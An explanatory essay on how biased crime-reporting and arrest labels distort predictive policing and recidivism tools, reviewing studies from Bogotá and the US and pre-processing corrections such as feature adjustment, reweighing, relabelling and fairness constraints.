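Bogotá is one of the few cities with survey data on victimization and crime reporting for each district. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used these data to test a model that relies entirely on victims' reports. The city's chamber of commerce surveyed about 10,000 residents in 2014, asking whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of that year and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims, and between 13% and 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

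The researchers generated six years of artificial crime with a model like PredPol's, in which one crime can set off others nearby. To get the true crime, they deleted crimes at random until each district had the number that its population and victimisation rate implied. To get the crime that police would know about, they deleted more until the share of true crimes left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained one model on each version, using about four years of data, and had each model pick the 50 most dangerous one-kilometre squares on each of the next 189 days. They ran the whole simulation 50 times.

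The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. But the model trained on reported crimes predicted, on average, 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% reported.

The model selects a fixed number of hot spots across all districts, so a low reporting rate in one sends patrols to another. A square in Usaquén with 100 crimes would produce about 13 reports, while a square in Kennedy with 50 would produce 14 and rank higher. In the simulation, the least dangerous squares that the model selected in Rafael Uribe Uribe had on average 2.7 times as much true crime as those it selected in Kennedy. A simpler model that takes a weighted average of past crimes in each square made much the same errors, so PredPol's mathematics did not cause them.

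The errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén, which lost the most patrols relative to its crime, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, although it also contains poor neighbourhoods. The districts that received too many patrols ranged from working-class to middle-class. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's low reporting rate may come partly from its large share of burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider too minor to report. They could not test for racial differences because they had no demographic information on the people surveyed.

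One remedy is to divide each square's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. The researchers tried this using the exact rates from the simulation, which no real police force would have. The correction brought the number of hot spots in many districts close to the true count, but the model often picked the wrong squares within a district.

Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have 20 crimes. At a reporting rate of 13%, police should hear of two or three in each, but by chance they might hear of one in the first and four in the second. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 8 and 31 crimes. The correction multiplies the count in every square in the district by the same number, so it enlarges chance differences along with real ones. It also can't account for streets where people report less than their neighbours. To recover the true pattern, a developer would need a reporting rate for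 each square, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

Akpinar and colleagues scaled the population down to a fortieth to save computing time, which left few crimes in each square and made chance differences larger than they would be in a full-sized Bogotá. But PredPol's boxes are only 500 feet across, about 43 to a square kilometre, so a real police force would often work with counts just as small. Real surveys add another difficulty because they usually record where victims live. If a resident of Kennedy doesn't report a phone stolen in Usaquén, the survey will lower Kennedy's reporting rate, even though the missing record belongs to Usaquén.

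Newer studies help only a little with this problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the Baltimore study, applied a single reporting probability to all neighbourhoods and all crimes. A uniform rate shrinks every count by about the same proportion, so it can't produce the displacement seen in Bogotá. The paper lists the uniform rate among its limitations.

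*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method for finding places where victims' reports may be unreliable. The method learns from crime records which areas are similar, then checks whether each area's reporting profile is consistent with those of its peers. It needs no survey, so it is cheap to run almost anywhere. The paper states that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime. A police force could use the method to decide where to commission a survey, but if residents in a whole group of similar areas have stopped calling the police, none of those areas will stand out.

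### Officers who change the offence

When a victim reports a crime, an officer still has to classify it. If the model is trained to predict only burglary records, its data will leave out any burglary that the officer recorded as trespassing. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham examined how much such misclassification affects the kind of algorithm his company sold.

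Brantingham assumes that a biased officer acts against whichever member of the disfavoured group is present. If that person is the victim, the officer downgrades the crime or discourages a report, and the area looks safer than it is. If that person is the suspect, the officer upgrades the crime, and the area looks more dangerous than it is. Police learn of most crimes from the public, so Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common than upgrading. If he is right, a model trained to predict burglary or assault records is more likely to harm minority neighbourhoods through too little policing than through too much.

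To test the effect, he simulated crime at a single location with settings he chose, so he knew the correct answers. Background crimes occurred at an average of 0.5 a day, and each crime set off 0.6 more on average. One run produced 620 crimes. He removed 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of them at random to imitate downgrading, fitted the model again and repeated each test five times. To imitate upgrading, he added crimes in the same proportions.

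Removing crimes steadily lowered the estimated background rate. Even without bias, the estimates varied between runs by chance, and nearly all the effects of downgrading stayed within that range until it affected about 20% of crimes. Upgrading was a greater concern because its effects became hard to dismiss as chance once it affected more than about 5%.

These results are only partly reassuring, because chance raises a location's score in some months and lowers it in others, while a biased officer pushes it in the same direction every time. A 10% loss might be undetectable in any one square, but a neighbourhood of 50 squares could still lose several places on the list of hot spots. Brantingham recognises that a small change could drop a location near the cut-off from the list, but he did not simulate a whole city. He also acknowledges that random changes are unrealistic, and that the results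 might be quite different if officers were more likely to reclassify crimes that came in clusters.

He also deliberately excluded crimes that victims never report. His most severe test removed 20% of crimes, whereas in Bogotá between 67% and 87% were missing, depending on the district. The two studies are compatible, because small distortions in how officers classify crimes may have little effect on a place-based tool, while large differences in what victims report have a large effect.

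### Arrests, convictions and violence

A tool that makes predictions about individuals can rarely use victims' reports, because most victims can't name the offender. It needs arrest or conviction records, which police or courts have linked to a particular person.

A label that covers all arrests gives the model the most cases to learn from, but it also includes the drug and traffic offences over which officers have the most discretion.

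Using convictions instead of arrests excludes some people whom police arrested without good cause, because a prosecutor and a court have examined the evidence. But nearly every conviction starts with police action against a suspect, so conviction records still omit offenders whom police never caught. If courts convict half of the people arrested for drugs in each district, 100 arrests in A and 200 in B become 50 and 100 convictions, and B still looks twice as bad. That ratio would fall only if prosecutors and courts rejected a larger share of cases from B than from A, and it would rise if they rejected a larger share from A. Convictions also come later than arrests, so developers have to wait longer to learn the outcomes for people whom courts recently released.

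Many researchers have preferred to predict arrests for violent crimes, where officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Supporters of this label have called it the most unbiased one available. Fogliato and colleagues tested that view by calculating the share of about 3.5 million violent incidents that led to an arrest. Police in 16 US states reported these incidents to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, and each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

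| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

Where Black and White offenders' chances of arrest differed greatly, White offenders were more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests for robbery or assault would therefore tend to understate offending by Black people compared with White people, which is the opposite of the bias from training on drug arrests.

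Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis alone accounted for 51% of the incidents in Tennessee with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. Its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. But in South Carolina, the gap was large both in and outside the main cities.

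Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help identify suspects. The FBI data can't show which explanation is right, because they contain almost nothing about cooperation with police. Differences in recording practices and arrest laws may also contribute.

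The researchers also compared incidents with similar circumstances, such as the use of a weapon and whether the victim knew the offender. Most of the remaining racial gaps were small, and they changed depending on which cases were included. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers conclude that no single figure describes the effect of race on arrest, which leaves developers without one to correct for.

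If two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 20% chance of committing a simple assault that comes to police attention, local arrest rates make their chances of re-arrest about 5% and 11% respectively. A person-based tool that predicts re-arrest accurately will therefore score the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. Fogliato and colleagues warn that adjusting such a tool to make it fairer by race, using re-arrest data alone, could make it less fair as a predictor of re-offending.

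Even these arrest rates are probably too high, since they leave out unreported violence. Some arrests in the data may also be wrongful, and the researchers could not identify which.

Differences in arrest rates between offences cause a similar problem. Police make an arrest in a much smaller share of rapes than of aggravated assaults, so a tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime may rate someone likely to commit rape as lower risk than someone equally likely to commit an assault. Fogliato and colleagues recommend tools that account for these differences or that predict only the crime of interest, as some already do for violence between partners. Predicting a narrower set of crimes leaves fewer cases to learn from, and it would not remove the difference between Memphis and Nashville, which arises within a single offence.

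## Removing race and the variables that stand in for it

After choosing a label, a developer decides which features, or pieces of information about a person or place, the model may use to predict it. Race is usually the first feature excluded. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) surveyed the risk tools commonly used in American criminal justice and found that all of them exclude race. Some also leave out education or socioeconomic status, because these can act as *proxies*, features that indirectly carry information about race.

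Deleting race does little if the remaining features depend on it. In the example of districts A and B, a model that uses only where people live scores A's residents at 1% and B's at 2%, although the two districts have equal rates of offending. Suppose that 20% of A's residents and 80% of B's are Black, and the rest are white. Black residents will then score 1.8% on average and white residents 1.2%, even though the model does not use race.

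### Why one proxy leads to another

The developer could also delete the district or postcode, but a person's criminal record contains much of the same information. If each recorded offence led to the arrest of a different person, after a year 100 residents of A and 200 residents of B would have a prior arrest. A model that treats a prior arrest as a sign of risk would flag twice as many people in B as in A.

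Age at first arrest has the same problem. If people start offending at 15 and commit one offence a year, a 10% chance of arrest each time means their first arrest comes on average at the tenth offence, when they are 24. With a 20% chance, it comes at the fifth, when they are 19. A model that associates an early first arrest with a long criminal career will rate B's residents as more dangerous because police caught them sooner.

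Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, tested whether six features were associated with race in the records that ProPublica collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The features were age, sex, adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. All six were associated with race. For each, an association that strong would occur by chance less than one time in a million, and the evidence was strongest for adult prior offences.

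Some developers go further and remove every feature that correlates strongly with race. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) call this approach suppression in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. Suppression may leave very little to predict with. In data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used inputs were correlated with race, including the current charge and prior criminal history.

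### Making every feature independent of race

Johndrow and Lum proposed keeping the features but transforming them so that they no longer contain information about race. They consider a model fair if its predictions are statistically independent of race, meaning that the scores have the same distribution in every racial group. A model will meet this standard if all its features, taken together, are independent of race.

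The method starts with one feature and replaces each person's value using this formula:

adjusted value = F⁻¹(F_race(x))

Here x is the original value, F_race(x) is the person's percentile within their own racial group, and F⁻¹ gives the value at that percentile in the whole population. Suppose three prior arrests put a white defendant at the 70th percentile of white defendants, and five put a Black defendant at the 70th percentile of Black defendants. Both receive the value at the 70th percentile of the whole population, which might be four arrests.

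Combinations of features can still reveal race after each feature has been adjusted separately. Being young and having a long record, for example, might still be more common in one group even after age and record length have each been balanced. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the features one at a time, starting with age. For prior offences, they estimate each person's percentile among people of the same race and the same adjusted age, and they adjust each later feature to account for all the earlier ones.

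Counts need an extra step because many people share the same value. If 40% of a group have no prior arrests, they all fall between percentiles 0 and 40, so the method assigns each of them a random percentile in that range. Johndrow and Lum created 50 adjusted datasets and averaged the results so that a person's score wouldn't depend on a single draw.

They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict re-arrest within two years. When they only left out race, the model gave Black defendants much higher scores than the other groups. When they used the adjusted features, the groups' score distributions were almost identical, and the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than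 guessing. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 on the same data.

The errors changed more than the overall accuracy did. The table shows the results when the model flags anyone whose predicted chance of re-arrest is above 50%.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged among people not re-arrested, race left out | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Share flagged among people not re-arrested, features adjusted | 18% | 22% | 19% |
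| Share re-arrested among people flagged, race left out | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Share re-arrested among people flagged, features adjusted | 75% | 63% | 65% |

When errors were measured by re-arrest, the adjustment wrongly flagged more white and Hispanic people, which is a reason to object to it if re-arrest is a good measure of crime. Johndrow and Lum reply that re-arrest is itself racially biased, so these error rates can't show whether the model is fair. The same argument applies to the small loss in AUC.

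### What the adjustment assumes

Johndrow and Lum had no measure of reoffending to correct the label with. They argued that, without adequate evidence that racial groups reoffend at different rates, the reasonable assumption is that they reoffend at the same rate. This assumption is easiest to defend for drug use, where surveys support it. For robbery and assault, equalising scores could remove a difference that victims also report.

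The method also assumes that re-arrest measures reoffending without bias among people of the same race. Districts A and B show what happens when it doesn't. District has only two values, so the method has to move some people at random. It treats three-eighths of B's Black residents as if they lived in A, and three-eighths of A's white residents as if they lived in B. Half of each racial group then counts as living in each district. A model trained on this data gives a score of 1.3% to people counted in A and 1.7% to people counted in B. Averaging over many random draws produces these scores:

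| Residents | Number | True chance of offending | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, district A | 2,000 | 10% | 1% | 1.30% |
| Black, district B | 8,000 | 10% | 2% | 1.55% |
| White, district A | 8,000 | 10% | 1% | 1.45% |
| White, district B | 2,000 | 10% | 2% | 1.70% |

Both racial groups now average 1.5%, as the method is designed to achieve. But within each group, residents of B still score higher than residents of A, because police record more of their offences. White residents of B have the highest scores of all. Johndrow and Lum's method can protect several variables at once, so a developer could make the features independent of district too. But the developer would need to know which variables affect the recording rate, and would lose useful information by protecting one that reflects real differences in offending.

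### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is arrest, an extra feature can improve a model's predictions of arrest while making its predictions of behaviour worse. Many developers therefore take a risk when they give a model every feature they have and expect the useless ones to have little effect.

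Suppose two people, one from district A and one from district B, have two drug arrests each. At A's recording rate of 10%, two arrests represent about 20 offences, and at B's rate of 20% they represent about ten. The resident of A has probably offended more and is therefore more likely to offend again. But the resident of B may still be more likely to be arrested again, because past offending is only a rough guide to future offending, while B's heavier policing continues. In that case, a model that includes the district will rank the two correctly by risk of arrest but wrongly by risk of offending. Without the district, the model will give them the same score, which is closer to their actual risks of offending.

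The condition for leaving out a feature involves two links, both measured among people who are alike on the model's other features. The developer should drop the feature if it is linked to arrest in one direction and to behaviour in the opposite direction. In symbols, the condition is:

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

Y is the true outcome, Y′ is the label, Z is the feature in question and X is the set of other features. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. E is an average. If the model's prediction changes by a constant amount for each unit of Z, the condition guarantees that:

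E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] < E[(Ŷ_X,Z − Y)²]

The model without Z (Ŷ_X) predicts behaviour with a smaller average squared error than the model with it (Ŷ_X,Z). The same holds if Z is linked to arrest but not to behaviour. The paper's general formula implies that dropping Z also helps when its covariances with behaviour and arrest are both positive, as long as the covariance with behaviour is less than half the covariance with arrest. If arrest differed from behaviour only by random noise unrelated to the features, extra information would generally improve predictions of both.

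Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the result with an artificial population in which arrests depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. They set the effect of neighbourhood on arrest (α), the effect of behaviour on arrest (γ) and the link between past and future behaviour (δ) all to 0.4. When neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, its covariance with future behaviour among people with equal past arrests is −αγδ, or −0.064 (derived in an earlier version of the paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, 2023). Its covariance with future arrests is about +0.31. Because the signs are opposite, the model should leave neighbourhood out.

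The researchers next used the records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of previous arrests. Another also knew whether the latest arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests. The records didn't show who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it:

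chance of reoffending = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + previous arrests/2 + ρZ)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between such districts and offending. With ρ at zero, a 30-year-old with one previous arrest has a 31% chance of reoffending. With ρ at −0.5, the chance falls to 21% in a heavily policed district.

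The model without location predicted the simulated offending better whenever ρ was negative, and the model with location did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrests were real, but the researchers chose the values of ρ, so the results don't establish whether this county should use location, only which belief about offending would justify each choice. A developer can use police data to calculate how a feature relates to arrest, but usually has to assume how it relates to behaviour.

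Health data allowed a test against a closer measure of the true outcome. Hospitals had used predicted medical spending to choose patients for extra care, although they wanted to find the sickest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model on 150 features and another on 128, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Part of the reason is that Black patients had tended to receive less care than other patients who were equally sick, so less had been spent on them.

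### Postcodes in Durham

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to sort people in custody by their risk of offending over the next two years. Officers could offer those at moderate risk a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. HART did not use race as a feature, but it did use postcode. Most of its other features described the person's criminal history. Critics warned that postcodes could stand in for race or poverty and keep police attention on the same areas. The force decided to remove postcode data when it revised the tool.

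Removing a postcode feature stops the tool from using it to score two people with identical records differently. By Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition, this should also improve predictions of behaviour if people from heavily policed postcodes offend no more than others of the same age and record. If they do offend more, removing the feature could make the predictions worse. Custody records alone can't show which is true. The criminal histories left in the tool also depend on where police patrol.

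Removing location data also prevents a model from adjusting a person's arrest record for how heavily police patrol the area where that person lives.

### Letting the model see race

Some researchers would give a model access to race so that it can score the same record differently for different groups. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, describe a tool that scores two burglars, one Black and one white, who each have two earlier convictions for drug possession. Everything else in their records adds six points to each score, and ten points counts as high risk. The tool adds two points per drug conviction for white defendants but only one for Black defendants, because police disproportionately target Black Americans for drug arrests. The white defendant therefore scores ten, which is high risk, and the Black defendant scores eight.

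A model won't necessarily learn those weights. Suppose the same 1,000 people in each district commit one drug offence every year. Someone arrested in A has a 10% chance of arrest the following year, and someone arrested in B has a 20% chance. A model that predicts drug arrests and has district as an input will therefore give an arrest in B more weight, which is the opposite of the correction Purves and Davis describe. To learn the right correction, the model needs a label that policing distorts less than it distorts the features. Otherwise, the developer has to set the weights using outside evidence.

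Medicine provides an example of a biased feature that race can help to correct. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on cancer risk by Anna Zink and colleagues. Family histories of cancer are more likely to be incomplete for Black patients because of past disparities in access to health care. The researchers found that a model that included race could correct for this.

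Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, compared three ways of reducing bias, using a matched sample of 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision. The models either omitted race, were blinded to its effects or had access to it. All of them predicted arrest for a violent crime about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between their scores and race ranged from zero to 0.21. A developer could therefore greatly weaken the link between scores and race with almost no loss of measured accuracy.

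Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving the model access to race, rather than removing that link, could do most to equalise error rates and improve *calibration*. A model is calibrated if people with the same score are arrested at the same rate whatever their race. But they judged the models against arrests. If police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black ones, as Fogliato and colleagues found for robbery and assault, a model calibrated to arrests would reproduce that distortion in its scores.

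### The legal objection in the United States

A government that uses race to correct a risk score may violate the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. Yang and Dobbie explain that courts apply "strict scrutiny" to policies that treat individuals differently by race, even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. The government must show that the policy serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. When Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020, universities could still count race as a "plus factor" in admissions. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, which probably makes a racial correction to risk scores harder to defend.

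Johndrow and Lum's method is open to this objection because it requires a defendant's race to calculate the adjusted features, so two people with identical records but different races can receive different scores.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks that some uses of race should escape strict scrutiny. She accepts that separate risk thresholds for each race would probably be unlawful. But when race only determines which other features a model uses, she argues, its effect on any individual is too remote to count as unequal treatment, much like the effect of racial questions in the census. Purves and Davis reply with their example of two burglars, in which race alone determines who is rated high risk. The example is convincing, since no census answer changes an identifiable person's sentence. Purves and Davis still think that race-specific weights might survive strict scrutiny, because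 more accurate predictions could in principle benefit every racial group, whereas a higher threshold for Black defendants alone puts all white defendants at a relative disadvantage.

*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that an algorithm design that considers race is not always discriminatory. It argues that courts should apply the heavy burden of affirmative-action law only after finding that a particular design discriminates.

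Yang and Dobbie try to meet the objection by using race only when they train the model. In their first method, the model learns the effect of race separately, so that the weights on prior arrests and other features don't reflect it. The model then calculates scores without using each defendant's race. Their second method trains the model only on white defendants and applies it to everyone. The criminologist Richard Berk has proposed a similar white-trained model, with further adjustments because Black and white offenders tend to have different records. Yang and Dobbie estimate that either of their methods would lead New York City to detain substantially fewer Black defendants than the tools in common use would.

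Both of Yang and Dobbie's methods give equal scores to people with equal records. This is their main legal attraction, but people with the same record may not have committed the same number of offences. If all of A's residents were white and all of B's were Black, a model trained only on white people would learn only from A, where two arrests represent about 20 offences. It would then give the same score to residents of B with two arrests, who had committed only about ten.

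## Reweighting and relabelling the training data

A developer can keep every feature and change the training data instead, either by giving some records more weight than others or by changing some of the labels. Both changes happen before training, so the finished model does not need race as an input.

### Weighting records by group and label

A standard way to set the weights is *reweighing*, which Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each record gets this weight:

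weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have that group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually do. Combinations that are more common than expected get a weight below 1, and rarer ones get a weight above 1. Some learning programs cannot use weights, so the developer duplicates some records and deletes others to match the weights.

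In the example of districts A and B, suppose the group is the district and each recorded offence belongs to a different resident. Half of the 20,000 residents live in B, and 300 residents, or 1.5%, have a recorded offence. If district and record were unrelated, 0.75% of all residents would live in B and have a record. The actual share is 1%, so each of B's recorded offenders gets a weight of 0.75 (0.75% divided by 1%). A's recorded offenders make up 0.5% of residents, so each gets a weight of 1.5. After weighting, B's 200 recorded offenders count as 150, and so do A's 100. Residents without a record keep weights very close to 1.

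A model trained on the weighted data scores residents of both districts at 1.5%. If both groups offend at the same rate, it is right to score them equally, but the scores are still far below the true rate of 10%. Reweighing keeps the total at 300 offences and cannot add the 1,700 that police never recorded.

A developer who knew the recording rates would instead divide 1 by each district's rate to get its weight. The right weights depend on which situation produced the counts of 100 and 200:

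| True offences in A and B | Weights that would recover them | A's weight compared with B's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 10 and 5 | Twice as large |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 10 and 10 | The same |
| 1,000 and 4,000 | 10 and 20 | Half as large |

Reweighing makes A's weight twice as large as B's in every case, because the formula uses only the recorded counts. This ratio is right if offending is equal. If B really has twice as much crime, reweighing erases that difference, and if B has four times as much, it shrinks a figure for B that was already too low.

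Kamiran and Calders acknowledge this assumption in an example about a hospital survey, in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. They explain that using their method there means assuming that differences between hospitals are more likely to come from the interviewers than from the patients. A developer who reweights crime records makes the same assumption about police. Surveys support the assumption for drug use in Oakland, but victims' descriptions of their attackers count against it for robbery.

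A developer need not remove the whole difference between groups. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that existing techniques do this even when another attribute, such as education, explains part of the difference. If B had more young men than A, a developer could compare residents of the same age and sex and remove only the difference that remained. But the developer has to choose which attributes count as explanations. Previous arrests would appear to explain much of the gap between A and B, and accepting that explanation would leave the bias in place.

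### Balanced data and unbalanced predictions

Developers usually want to balance the data by race. Suppose again that 20% of A's residents and 80% of B's are Black, and the rest are white. Of the 300 recorded offenders, 180 are then Black and 120 are white. Reweighing gives each Black offender a weight of 0.83 and each white offender a weight of 1.25, so each group counts as 150 offenders.

The weighted data still have more recorded offenders in B (183) than in A (117), so a model whose only input is where people live will still give residents of B higher scores. Black residents will score 1.7% on average and white residents 1.3%, compared with 1.8% and 1.2% before reweighting. Balancing the training data perfectly by race has removed only a third of the gap in the scores.

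Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on a dataset of 1,994 US communities, which they split into two groups by the share of residents who were Black. The task was to predict whether a community had a high or low rate of violent crime. With an ordinary decision tree, the two groups' rates of favourable predictions differed by 40 percentage points, and deleting the race attribute narrowed the gap only to 38 points. Their methods narrowed it considerably with little loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy against the unaltered labels, but concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced those labels.

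### Changing the labels

*Massaging*, another of Kamiran and Calders's methods, changes the same number of labels in each group:

labels to change in each group = gap in rates × size of one group × size of the other ÷ total

The rate of recorded offending differs by one percentage point between A and B, so the number of labels to change in each district is 0.01 × 10,000 × 10,000 ÷ 20,000, or 50. The developer relabels 50 of B's recorded offenders as non-offenders and 50 of A's residents without a record as offenders, which brings both districts to 150 labelled offenders. To limit the loss of accuracy, the developer uses a preliminary model to rank everyone by risk, then picks the lowest-ranked offenders in B and the highest-ranked non-offenders in A.

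Even if people in both districts offend at the same rate, massaging corrects the totals by mislabelling individuals. If the records are accurate, all 50 people cleared in B had offended. In A, 900 of the 9,900 residents without a record offended, so choosing 50 of them at random would find only about five offenders. The ranking might find more, but it comes from a model trained on the same police records.

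Reweighing creates no false labels, but it uses the offenders whom police caught to represent those they missed. If police in A mostly catch people who deal drugs in the street, the model will learn more about street dealing from the extra weight, but nothing about dealing indoors.

### Recovering the labels before the bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, prefer weighting partly for a legal reason. They warn that a court could treat altered labels as falsified data. Their method starts from an assumption about how the bias arose. They suppose that a true set of labels exists, that it is fair by some chosen definition, and that someone who meant to be accurate but was biased produced the labels in the data. In mathematical terms, the observed probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, given a certain amount of bias. They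 measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It follows that:

true probability of a label ∝ observed probability × exp(Σ λₖcₖ)

Each cₖ expresses a fairness requirement, and each λₖ measures how much correction that requirement needs. One common requirement is *demographic parity*, under which the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of every group. The formula then multiplies the odds of the label by a constant factor for each group. The developer doesn't know the factors, so an algorithm searches for them:

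1. Train a model with equal weights on all records.
2. Compare the share of positive predictions in each group with the overall share.
3. Raise a group's λ if its share is too low, and lower it if the share is too high.
4. Weight the group's positive records by e^λ ÷ (1 + e^λ) and its negative records by 1 ÷ (1 + e^λ).
5. Train the model again and repeat from the second step.

The algorithm checks the predictions, so it can close the gap that reweighing left between Black and white residents. A simplified version that adjusted only the weights of recorded offenders would end with a weight of 0.5 for each Black offender and 1.75 for each white one. The recorded offenders in each district would then have a total weight of 150, and everyone would get the same score.

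Jiang and Nachum prove that, if their assumption holds, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that it changes how much different kinds of people count. For demographic parity, however, the assumption includes equal rates of offending, which is disputed. The assumption also fits a biased official better than a victim who never calls the police.

Under-recording also has a different mathematical form, because it multiplies probabilities while the method multiplies odds. At B's recording rate of 20%, a resident with a 10% chance of offending has a 2% chance of a recorded offence, and a resident with a 50% chance has a 10% chance. A factor that restores the first resident's 2% to 10% will raise the second resident's 10% only to 38%, so the method would understate the risk of the most frequent offenders.

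The most direct test used images of handwritten digits, whose true labels were known. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the altered labels was right 88.2% of the time, their method raised this to 96.2%, and training on the true labels gave 97.9%. But they had supplied the method with the share of digits that should be twos (10%). For crime records, the equivalent would be the true rate of offending, which a developer would have to get from an outside benchmark.

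Jiang and Nachum's results on criminal-justice data are harder to interpret. On COMPAS data, their method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. On the data about US communities, the violation fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. This is a much larger loss of accuracy than Kamiran and Calders reported, perhaps because Jiang and Nachum balanced eight overlapping racial groups instead of two. The communities also differ sharply in violent crime. In Ceccon and colleagues' 2025 version of the same data, 73% of the communities classed as white had low violent crime, compared with 18% of the others. As in Johndrow and Lum's test, the labels may be biased, so some of the extra errors may actually be correct predictions.

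### When a fairness constraint recovers the best model

Fairness requirements usually reduce a model's accuracy, but Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that they can improve it when the training data are biased. Under certain conditions, the model that makes the fewest errors on the biased data, among those that satisfy a fairness requirement, is also the best possible model for the true data.

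Blum and Stangl's proof concerns two groups, one with correct data and one with damaged data. In the damaged group, each positive record stays in the file with probability β_pos and each negative record with probability β_neg. Each positive record that remains is mislabelled as negative with probability ν. They have hiring in mind, where a positive is a good candidate, but the mathematics is the same if a positive is an offender. Damage could then mean that police fail to identify some offenders, or that some non-offenders never enter the file.

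The requirement, *equal opportunity*, is that the model have the same true positive rate in both groups. The best model can still meet it on the damaged data because the damage affects positives at random. A model that finds 70% of a group's offenders, for example, will also find about 70% of those whom police recorded. The requirement also makes labelling everyone in the damaged group negative a worse option, because the model would then have to do the same in the other group, where this would cause many errors.

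The result holds if both of these inequalities do:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is the damaged group's share of the population, and η is the error rate of the best possible model on the true data. If either inequality fails because its sum is negative, training will select a model that gives everyone the same label, which is negative if the upper inequality fails and positive if the lower one does.

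These limits are fairly generous. Suppose the damaged group is half the population, no records are missing, and η is 31%, about the error rate of Jiang and Nachum's uncorrected COMPAS model. The best model can then be recovered if fewer than 55% of the damaged group's positives are mislabelled. If η is 40%, the limit falls to 33%.

Blum and Stangl also compared equal opportunity with *equalised odds*, which also requires equal false positive rates, and with a form of reweighting that matches the share of positives in the two groups.

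| Method | Positives missing from the file | Positives mislabelled | Missing records and mislabelling together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best model within the limits | Recovers it within the limits | Recovers it within the limits |
| Equalised odds | Recovers it within the limits | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers it | Recovers it | Can fail |

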